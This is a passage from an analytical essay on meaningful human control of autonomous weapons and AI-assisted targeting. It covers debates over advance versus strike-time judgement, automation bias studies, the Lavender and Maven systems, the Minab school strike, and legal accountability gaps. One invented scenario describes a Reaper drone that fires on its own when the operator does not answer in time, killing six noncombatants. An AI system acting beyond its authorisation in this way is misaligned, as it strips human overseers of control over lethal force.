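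These rules seem to require someone to check a particular target late in the process, using current information. That person will often be at the tactical level, though headquarters staff with live video may know more about a target than the unit about to fire. Roff and Moyes's demand for judgement at the lowest level makes most sense as a rough way to get this late check, because a rule about rank would exclude people who may be better informed.

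### The case for control set in advance

Wood argues that people can control a weapon without watching it or being able to stop it. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them, and holds that people need to be in only the policy loop.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell tanks from cars, but cannot tell tanks from bulldozers. Someone who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it on farmland only at night, when tanks may be moving and farmers are probably at home. If a soldier sends it to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square, each armoured vehicle it hits is a result the soldier intended. If it hits a bulldozer instead, and the soldier knew this could happen, Wood holds that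 the soldier still controlled the weapon and is responsible for using it. The soldier must understand the weapon well enough to foresee its effects, and Wood assumes that the weapon cannot learn new behaviour in the field.

Wood also objects to the phrase "individual attacks". If every warhead that lands is an attack, the phrase would rule out ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads, because their users cannot know exactly what conditions each warhead will meet. Wood adds that an attack in international law can be a larger concerted effort. This is a good argument against counting every shot as a separate attack, but Roff and Moyes do not do so.

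Wood's account is persuasive about responsibility. It less clearly supplies the judgement Article 57 calls for, because Wood counts even a person who fires blindly into the air as controlling the gun, though in a criminal way. One of the armoured vehicles in the soldier's map square might be parked beside a school. The soldier wanted all such vehicles destroyed and may never have considered this one. Wood requires people to think beforehand about which bystanders might be present, and so would criticise a careless soldier, but a careful one could still fail to foresee a school bus stopping there an hour after launch.

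*Autonomous weapons and human control*, a 2018 post by the legal scholar Tim McFarland on the ICRC's law blog, goes further and argues that "autonomous control is human control". The post does not represent the ICRC's position. On this view, people define a weapon's decision process when they write its software, so the choice of whether to use an autonomous weapon is between a human decision made "live" and one specified earlier. The operator may select individual targets, or make "broader, more policy-like decisions" and leave the software to apply them.

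A reader of the post asked how the programmers could still have control once a machine had learned something they had not anticipated. The author replied that developers would have to restrict what it could learn and verify the results, and acknowledged that some questions about learning remained open. Even if a machine learns nothing, a programmer can determine how it will treat lorries without having judged a strike on any particular lorry, just as a legislator who writes a sentencing law affects every later trial without having judged any defendant. The post shows that every autonomous strike has a human origin, but Article 36 had already granted this in 2013, when it complained that the same was true of every weapon.

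### Judgement across the weapon's life

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* spreads the judgement over more people, namely developers, commanders and operators. Developers select the training data and design the interface. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and on what conditions, and the article says these decisions can have more effect than a last-minute intervention. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop it if necessary, but in some ways they have the least control. The article argues that states should specify who exercises judgement, when and where.

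Trabucco's essay for the Modern War Institute makes a similar case with an invented incident. A Reaper drone alerts its operators that a vehicle carrying enemy forces will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and the drone fires without an answer, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful control, because the designers also shaped what happened, as did the campaign planner who had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas.

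Trabucco criticises Article 36's original elements on similar grounds, arguing that the law already requires attackers to gather information and that requiring a person to authorise each attack removes the speed that makes autonomy useful. Trabucco accepts that accountability matters, but argues that it comes after the attack and does not affect how the weapon performs. This last criticism seems hasty, since commanders who expect to be held accountable for a weapon may use it more carefully.

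Both pieces identify many points at which an army could prevent a bad strike, but neither shows that judgement at those points makes a later decision unnecessary. The Reaper case suggests that a later decision is still needed. The designers and the planner had made their decisions earlier, without knowing about this vehicle or the people near it. A rule that the drone must not fire without an order would have prevented the deaths, though the vehicle might have escaped.

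### Replies from the campaigners and the ICRC

Human Rights Watch replied to arguments of this kind in a May 2025 statement to the chair of the Geneva group. It agreed that absolute human control is unnecessary and that limits set in advance can contribute to control, depending on their quality and on how early people set them. But it argued that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because proportionality requires weighing harm against advantage in surroundings that can change quickly.

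This answers Wood only if we know when an attack happens. SIPRI puts the earliest plausible start at the moment when an activated weapon begins comparing sensor data with its target profile, and the latest at the moment when it applies force. If a munition circles for 20 hours, a judgement made at launch would be timely on the first view but could be nearly 20 hours old on the second. "Not long before" is therefore more useful wording than "at the time of attack", although it also does not specify how long the interval may be.

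Human Rights Watch also doubts that armies would use the weapons only in the safe settings their advocates describe. Supporters of cluster munitions said they would be safe against tanks in a desert, but states then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. This is a serious reason to distrust promises about limits, but it does not refute Wood's claim that a person who does keep to them has exercised judgement.

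The organisation Article 36 draws the distinction by what a commander specifies. Its paper *Target profiles* (2019) contrasts weapons that apply force to a "what" with cases in which a commander has stipulated "where and when" force should occur. A later briefing, *Targeting people* (2019), also focuses on attacks whose planners do not stipulate specific times and places for force. This is why a long-range shell worries the group less than a short-range drone that searches for targets. The gun crew may be thirty kilometres away, but it has chosen the place and the time. Still, the group does not demand that someone approve each sensor-triggered strike. It proposes rules on target profiles and on the use of such weapons. This resembles Wood's policy loop, except that states, not the user, write the rules.

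The ICRC draws on both positions. It says that people cannot delegate legal judgements to machines, as Roff and Moyes would, but its test for commanders lets them make those judgements before activation, under strict limits. It counts each engagement as an attack and allows a limited number of them, so one activation can lawfully lead to several attacks without a new order between them. That conflicts with the sixth point of the 2016 argument, unless advance approval of strikes on unknown objects counts as an order for each strike.

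### Roff's later account of control

In the 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff writes that meaningful human control is a set of processes and rules and has never meant physical control. Wood quotes this as a sign that even critics of autonomous weapons are changing their minds. But the statement is compatible with the 2016 paper, which asked for human orders and legal judgements, not physical control of the weapon. Roff's "processes and rules" could include a requirement that a person authorise each attack.

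The emphasis still differs considerably. Roff now says that the attack makes sense conceptually as the unit of analysis, but somewhat less sense in practice for legal reviews, which assess whether a weapon can be used lawfully at all. For Roff, the real difficulty is authorisation and delegation, meaning which powers a commander may hand on and to whom, but the essay leaves the limits of permissible delegation for later. The 2016 paper had set one such limit by not allowing higher commanders to satisfy the requirement with general orders.

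Roff also imagines an autonomous combat aircraft that flies to given coordinates, assesses enemy threats, chooses a missile, fires it and flies home. Roff says this aircraft could be entirely permissible under meaningful human control, or might not be. It fits the 2016 rule if the flight contains a single attack that a person has judged. If the aircraft fired at a second threat an hour later, the 2016 paper would require another order, but the 2024 essay does not say whether one is needed. The two texts agree about what control consists of, but the later one neither insists on the tactical requirement nor withdraws it.

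### Where the sides part

Neither side wants a person to guide every shot, and neither defends a weapon that may search anywhere for an unlimited time. They disagree about whether a judgement about a type of target, within a chosen area and period, can count as a judgement about the particular strike that follows. Participants in SIPRI's workshop disagreed on nearly the same question. Some thought a user must foresee only what the weapon will engage, while others thought the user must also foresee where and when. The United States holds that a commander may use an autonomous weapon against specific targets the commander did not know about when activating it.

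The disagreement grows with the time between launch and impact. Wood accepts that a longer gap calls for more precautions, but denies that a gap of any length undermines control by itself. Roff and Moyes, and Human Rights Watch, hold that the earlier judgement eventually no longer covers the attack, and a person has to judge again. If our munition searches an empty valley for ten minutes while the commander's information is fresh, the two views may well lead to the same answer. If it searches a farming district for 20 hours, Wood could accept the original decision as long as its limits still made a wrongful strike unlikely, whereas Roff and Moyes would want someone to look at the district again before the munition struck.

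## When human approval falls short of control

Roff and Moyes's second premise was that pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding why, is not control. Human approval can still look like the safe alternative to an autonomous weapon, because if a person looks at every target shortly before the strike, nobody has to argue about where one attack ends and the next begins. How often people approve a computer's suggestions without understanding the reasons for them is partly an empirical question.

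### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. People make errors of commission when they act on a machine's bad advice, for example by approving a strike on a pipe lorry that software has labelled a launcher. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an analyst doesn't look for civilians near a target.

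People can also trust a machine too little and reject its advice despite evidence that it does better than they do. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. The Patriot crews of 2003 made the opposite mistake. Telling operators to be more suspicious of machines might therefore prevent some wrongful strikes and cause others.

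Improving a targeting system may reduce its errors but also make people less likely to catch the ones that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 200 correct suggestions has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

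### Two experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a military version of the problem on 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to make each of ten identifications, with parts of the aircraft hidden. After most answers, a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, suggested an identification that was as likely to be wrong as right, and the participant could switch to it. Some participants read that this adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and others that it was still being tested.

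Participants switched after 23% of suggestions. When an AI made the suggestion, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. Participants who answered every practice question correctly switched after 18% of AI suggestions, compared with over 25% for those who got them all wrong.

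Switching was not necessarily a mistake, since half the advice was right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to consider the advice. The experiment is better evidence about who relies on AI than about how often a trained operator would approve a wrong target.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. These percentages are shares of all the rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for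 the comparison group, according to the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences such as practice scores.

The cadets apparently rejected good advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of rounds compared with 45.1%, but these figures are doubtful. The paper counts a failure to switch after correct advice as a rejection, and its total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. The total therefore seems to include many rounds in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the algorithm, so there was nothing to reject.

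Neither experiment measured errors of omission, and no participant had a superior waiting, a queue of further targets or a life at stake. Stakes probably matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether an offender would reoffend. When experts did their usual kind of work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for trained officers, but only if their superiors reward them for catching errors and not for the number of targets they approve.

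### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza as potential bombing targets. The investigation relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to its main findings, quoted in Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, with no requirement to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the system had marked someone. One officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was a man. The officers did this knowing that about 10% of the markings were errors.

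In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover cites the *Guardian*'s figure of 37,000 potential targets. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Checking that the target is a man would remove only women, and would not catch a man with only a loose connection to a militant group, which is one of the errors the investigation described.

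The army replied that the computer's output was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviewed targets carefully, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the claim that decisions took only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the way the army used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

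Records of the approvals could show how long they took, but the public has only the competing accounts. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important decision was the commanders' choice of a threshold, not the officer's hurried approval. The army's reply is weaker on the main complaint, because "a human makes the final decision on advice" would also describe an officer who approves everything in 20 seconds.

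### Maven in the war against Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, is a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence data and tools for planning strikes. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Maven's speed is better documented than its accuracy. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In the same data, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably changed since then.

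American use of Maven against Iran is well established. Senior US officials said it helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, and the total reached 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Claude was one part of the larger system (Defense One, 2026). This pace does not show how carefully people reviewed each target, since staff may have prepared many of them before the war.

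On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to the monitoring group Airwars (2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises what officials told Bloomberg about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although satellite images had shown new walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

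How much the AI contributed is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both could be true. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who hold people responsible, and adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. A UN fact-finding mission nevertheless called the school "clearly identifiable", according to Keaten's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). A person could have approved this strike conscientiously, with plenty of time, and still have been wrong, because the only record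 on the screen contained the mistake.

One strike cannot show whether AI has made American targeting more or less accurate overall. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or improved accuracy. But the military also cut back its efforts to protect civilians in the same period. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon ended a programme that had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs the war, cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. A rise in civilian deaths could come from the software, the faster pace, the staff cuts or all of them together.

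### Why target suggestions escape the definitions

Under most definitions, neither Lavender nor Maven is an autonomous weapon. The characterization that the Geneva group adopted in September 2026 covers only systems that can engage a target without an operator's intervention. A target-suggestion system does not engage targets itself. A person approves its proposal, and a separate aircraft or missile attacks the location people have given it.

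Yet people may have less control over these strikes than over those of a tightly limited autonomous weapon. A ship's crew does not approve each shot that Phalanx fires, but it knows what the gun will fire at and can switch it off. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds may know almost nothing about why the system proposed it. The number of strikes also matters. Our launcher-hunting munition, with its invented error rate of 1%, can make at most one wrongful strike because it destroys itself in the attack. If a system with the same error rate proposes 1,000 targets and someone approves them all, about ten of the strikes will be wrongful.

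The chair of the Geneva group issued a draft for discussion, dated 26 July 2024, that would have closed part of this gap. It extended the description of an autonomous weapon to systems that "require only nominal human input after activation" and so operate without appropriate human involvement and judgement. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, by the campaign group Article 36, supported the addition as a guard against loopholes and bad-faith interpretations. Without the addition, a state could take a fully autonomous drone, add a prompt that the operator has three seconds to accept, and argue that the drone no longer fits the definition.

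The wording would work well for that drone but poorly for Lavender. It still covers only weapon systems, and only human input after someone has activated them, whereas officers using Lavender approve names on a list before any aircraft takes off. Article 36 seems to have wanted broader coverage, because its comments also oppose any "practice in the use of force" that lacks meaningful human control. The draft did not define "nominal" either. A state could claim that its approvals are not nominal because its manual tells officers to review each target, so the term needs a test based on what officers actually do.

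### When approval counts as control

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, to four different reviewers. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Reviewer | Approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Refuses one in five at random | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Refuses half of the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones | 905 | 50 | 5.5% |
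| Refuses 90% of the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones | 865 | 10 | 1.2% |

The reviewer who refuses 200 proposals at random may look vigilant, but a tenth of the approved strikes are still wrong. Approval adds control only to the extent that the reviewer is more likely to refuse a wrong target than a right one.

The reviewer needs information that comes from a different source than the proposal and could contradict it. At Minab, comparing a recent photograph with an older one might have been enough. The reviewer also needs time to use this information, and how much depends on the question. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a person is male, but it is hardly enough to establish that he is a fighter.

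The time available for each target depends on the workload. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 1,000 proposals need about 167 hours, or 14 people on twelve-hour shifts. With five people on the same shifts, each target gets 3.6 minutes, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on one must hurry through the others or let the queue grow. Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse, because without it even a reviewer who recognises a wrong target cannot prevent the attack. A refusal must stop the strike, at least until somebody has looked again, and must not damage the reviewer's career.

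Time and workload are the easiest of these to measure, because software can record when a proposal appeared, when someone approved it and how many other proposals were waiting. Logs can also show which sources the reviewer opened. Checking whether those sources were independent takes an audit, since two reports may both derive from one old database entry. Authority to refuse is even harder to measure, because investigators can check what happened to refused targets and to the people who refused them, but they cannot count the times a reviewer wanted to refuse but was afraid to.

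The refusal rate alone doesn't show how carefully a reviewer checks targets. A reviewer who refuses one target in a hundred may have excellent software or may have stopped checking. An army could find out which by mixing targets it knows are wrong into an exercise and counting how many the reviewer catches, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays their screeners check. The test would have to include subtle errors, such as a school inside an old military compound. Reviewers may also be more careful than usual if they know it is an exercise.

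### Do the remedies work?

The 2024 draft also said that states should reduce unwanted automation bias, but did not say how. The usual proposal is training, and the West Point result is consistent with it. However, the cadets differed from the public in many ways besides their training, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused the difference. In the earlier experiment, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none, which gives some reason to worry about short courses. But that experiment compared different people, so it does not show what happens to one person who takes a course.

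The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration, and it was sensible given what the cadets knew. But the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding to the description. Test results will help operators only if they are reported honestly and apply to the conditions in which the operators are working.

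Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective interface designs get users to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Designers might therefore have reviewers record their own view of a site before the targeting screen shows the system's assessment. This would reduce the speed that is the main reason for buying the system.

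After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares satellite images every week might well have detected the playground. The value of such a check depends on whether it uses different evidence from the first system. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of wrong targets together miss only 1%, but if both rely on the same outdated database, they may still miss 10%, and the human reviewer will see a target that two systems have confirmed.

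## After the use of force: investigation and accountability

Suppose our launcher-hunting munition has hit a lorry carrying pipes and killed the driver. The commander wanted to destroy a launcher, the engineers wanted to build a weapon that finds launchers, and the lawyers approved it for open desert. Somebody may have made a serious mistake, but that does not necessarily make anybody liable. Criminal courts, armies, states and civil courts each apply a different test of liability.

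### Criminal liability and the state of mind

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes under the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty. Part 3 of the Statute limits jurisdiction to natural persons, so the court cannot try a weapon or a company. A person can be liable for committing a crime, ordering it or helping with it. Helpers are generally liable only if they act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, which excludes an engineer who merely built a poor target profile.

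Under Article 30, a crime also requires intent and knowledge unless the law provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who knows only that the munition *may* hit a civilian lorry, and launches it without good reason, is reckless. Some legal systems have a related concept, *dolus eventualis*, which covers a person who foresees a harmful outcome and accepts the risk. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads Article 30 as excluding both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, and cites the court's Katanga case in support.

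The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went further, holding in the Galić case that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly. Marta Bo, an international lawyer, has explored reading the Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians in a similar way. But according to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, even this reading would often fail to establish guilt, because working with a machine changes what people know about the risks they are taking.

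For the commander who launched our munition, the possible results are roughly these:

| The commander's state of mind | War crime under the Rome Statute | If recklessness were enough | Military discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to hit civilian lorries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Never read the test report that described the risk | No | No | Yes |
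| Read the report, kept to the limits and was unlucky | No | No | No |

The distinction between "will" and "may" is harder to apply to weapons used in large numbers. In the smallest search in our earlier example, the munition had about a 9% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle instead of the launcher. A commander who launches one munition knows of that risk, but one who launches a hundred in similar searches should expect about nine strikes on civilian vehicles and can be more than 99.9% sure of at least one, if the errors are independent. A court's finding on whether the commander knew that civilians would die may then depend on whether it considers each launch separately or all of them together. A prosecutor would also have to explain why a known error rate amounts to a crime, since every army that fires thousands of shells knows that some will miss their targets.

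People can also be at fault for doing nothing. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a weapon that should attack a tank but targets a bus full of civilians. If an operator could have stopped it and chose not to, liability depends partly on whether the legal system treats failing to act as equivalent to acting. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that this equivalence seems to apply only to crimes defined by their results. Additional Protocol I defines unlawful attacks partly by the death or serious injury they cause, while the Rome Statute punishes launching them. The operator might therefore be guilty under a national law based on the Protocol but not at the International Criminal Court.

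### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if they had effective control over the forces that committed the crime, knew or should have known about it in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it or to refer it for investigation. The test for civilian superiors is more lenient, since they must have known about the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

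Command responsibility applies in the ordinary way if an operator deliberately sends a munition against a village and the commander ignores reports of it. It is hard to apply if no human subordinate has committed a crime. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, compares a fully autonomous weapon to a subordinate soldier and identifies four obstacles to holding the commander responsible. The weapon cannot form the intent that a crime requires. The commander may have no warning of what it will do, cannot punish it and may be unable to stop it, and so may lack effective control.

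Human Rights Watch also asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot of the same model. If the robots run identical software, the notice should surely cover all of them, because they would tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions. A commander would then have less excuse for a second wrongful strike by that model than for a crime by a second soldier. But the commander would have had no such notice before the first strike, which falls within what Human Rights Watch calls an "accountability-free period".

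### Discipline, state responsibility and civil claims

Military discipline covers much more conduct. An army can punish its members for negligence, breaking the rules of engagement or dereliction of duty without proving that anybody intended harm. The consequences range from a reprimand to a court martial, but the army itself largely decides whether to impose them.

The Rome Statute does not affect the responsibility of states. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations, even if no guilty individual has been identified. If staff failed to take a feasible precaution before the munition hit the lorry, the state could be responsible even though no one person had done enough to be criminally liable. The driver's family would struggle to enforce this responsibility,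 however, because in 2012 the International Court of Justice held that states are immune from civil suits in other states' courts even for serious violations.

Civil claims face similar immunities. Human Rights Watch focused on the United States because its courts are unusually open to claimants, but still found three barriers to suing the military. The government is immune from claims over policy choices (probably including the choice of weapon), claims over combat activities in wartime, and claims that arise abroad. The immunity for wartime combat blocked claims by the families of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down.

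The manufacturer is also immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a known danger. An army that sets the munition's recognition threshold itself before hostilities gains control over an important decision, but it also helps to protect the contractor from lawsuits. The rule does, however, give the contractor a reason to disclose that the software confuses lorries with launchers.

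Even without these immunities, the family would have to prove a defect, and a civilian death does not prove one, since a weapon that works as designed can kill civilians lawfully. A no-fault scheme would pay victims without such proof. Human Rights Watch rightly objects that such compensation neither punishes anyone nor deters further harm. But a family that has lost its income may reasonably prefer prompt payment to a lawsuit it will probably lose, and the state can pay while it investigates.

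### The accountability-gap argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, a philosophy paper that shares its title with Article 36's later one, gave the best-known moral version of the argument. Sparrow imagines an aircraft with advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. The argument about who should answer for this runs roughly as follows:

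1. It is permissible to use a weapon in war only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. People cannot justly answer for choices that they could neither control nor predict.
3. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that neither its programmers nor its commander can control or predict.
4. The weapon cannot answer for them either, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
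5. Nobody can justly answer for the resulting deaths, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow argues that respect for the enemy requires somebody to answer for each death. In his view, killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. On this view, accidents do not make a weapon impermissible unless it *typically* leaves nobody to answer for the people it kills. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but are too young to bear full responsibility.

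Human Rights Watch reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. It argues that prosecutors can seldom prove intent, that command responsibility does not fit fully autonomous weapons, and that immunity blocks civil claims. It therefore recommends banning these weapons.

The moral and legal versions of the gap apply to different weapons. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons are like long-range artillery, whose users take the risk of a stray shell and are responsible if one lands in the wrong place. Our munition is also like artillery, because it has no reasons of its own and does not learn in the field, so the commander can be morally responsible for launching it. The legal gap is a more immediate problem, because a commander who took an unjustified risk with the munition may not have committed an international crime.

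Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, replies that this gap already exists. A soldier who attacks a vehicle honestly believing it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller argues that autonomous weapons raise a special problem only if they widen the gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, answers that the existing gap results partly from choices, including laws that focus on intended harm and governments' unwillingness to pursue unintended harm. Bo also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare human and machine errors, since an analyst's assumption can become a flaw in the software, which then misleads an operator.

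Heller's point shows that the gap is no reason to single out autonomous weapons if people would have made the same mistakes just as often. But a software fault can affect every weapon that runs the software, while a soldier's false belief usually affects one attack. If nobody has to answer for the first mistake, the army may have less reason to look for the fault before it uses the other weapons.

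### A tool, an animal or a joint enterprise

Roff and Moyes argue that many of these difficulties come from treating autonomous weapons as agents. If the weapon is a tool, they say, existing law can deal with the people who use it. The obstacles to command responsibility that Human Rights Watch identifies then matter much less, because nobody needs to ask whether the weapon had criminal intent. But the user must still have had the required state of mind, so treating the weapon as a tool can establish who should answer for the lorry driver's death without showing that this person committed a crime.

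Roff and Moyes suggest that if existing law is not enough, states could refine it with notions such as recklessness or strict liability, which requires no fault. Strict liability would close the gap completely, but it would also punish a commander who read the report, kept to the limits and was unlucky, which is the unfairness Sparrow warns about. Strict liability seems acceptable for making a state pay compensation, but much less so for imprisoning someone.

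Miller (2025), a philosopher, argues that political leaders and commanders who use a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are morally responsible for the harm it causes. This is a good reply to the claim that people cannot answer for what they could not predict. The commander did not foresee that the munition would hit this lorry, but could foresee that it might hit one like it. It would still be fairer to blame the commander for taking the risk than to treat the death as a deliberate killing.

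Another proposal, from a then unpublished paper by Roff, compares near-term autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines and detect divers. If an animal does harm because nobody trained or looked after it properly, its handler or commander may be guilty of dereliction of duty. For our munition, the equivalent might be loading the wrong target profile, skipping a software update or using the weapon in a forest when the lawyers approved it only for desert. These failures are fairly easy to define and prove, and a prosecutor need not show that anyone wanted civilians to die.

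The comparison fails on training. Navy handlers train their own animals, but the engineers who trained our munition work for a contractor and are generally outside military discipline. A charge of dereliction may also seem an inadequate response to a massacre, and it would not apply if everyone did their duty and the munition killed the driver anyway.

Miller proposes holding groups responsible, meaning that each member is responsible jointly with the others. In one example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study video from a drone, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Miller considers them jointly responsible for the man's death because they share an aim and depend on one another. Joint responsibility would deny people an excuse that Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, quoted by Bo, observe in real targeting, where everyone involved in a strike can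 tell themselves that somebody else was to blame.

This is harder to extend to an engineer who labelled training images for a contractor three years earlier and had no part in planning the strike. Miller proposes designing jobs so that the duties exist beforehand. An army could, for example, make one named officer responsible for confirming that each launch meets the conditions of the weapons review. If the officer approved a launch over a forest in breach of those conditions, investigators would have a clear failure to examine. Miller also suggests that a whole unit might be criminally liable, with heavier punishment for commanders and some punishment for people who failed to report what they knew. The International Criminal Court could not try a unit, so this would require other law.

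According to Bo, nobody had faced prosecution as of May 2025 for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI-enabled targeting system. Bo expects courts to pay more attention to omissions and foreseeable risks, and warns that they may blame whoever was closest to the incident. In some aviation accidents, people continued to blame the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A drone operator who had seconds to veto a strike could be blamed in the same way.

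### What an investigation needs

These forms of responsibility are of little use unless someone finds out what happened. The Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I require states to prosecute grave breaches, such as wilfully attacking civilians. Human Rights Watch says that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also requires states to investigate alleged violations, and that failing to do so can be a separate breach.

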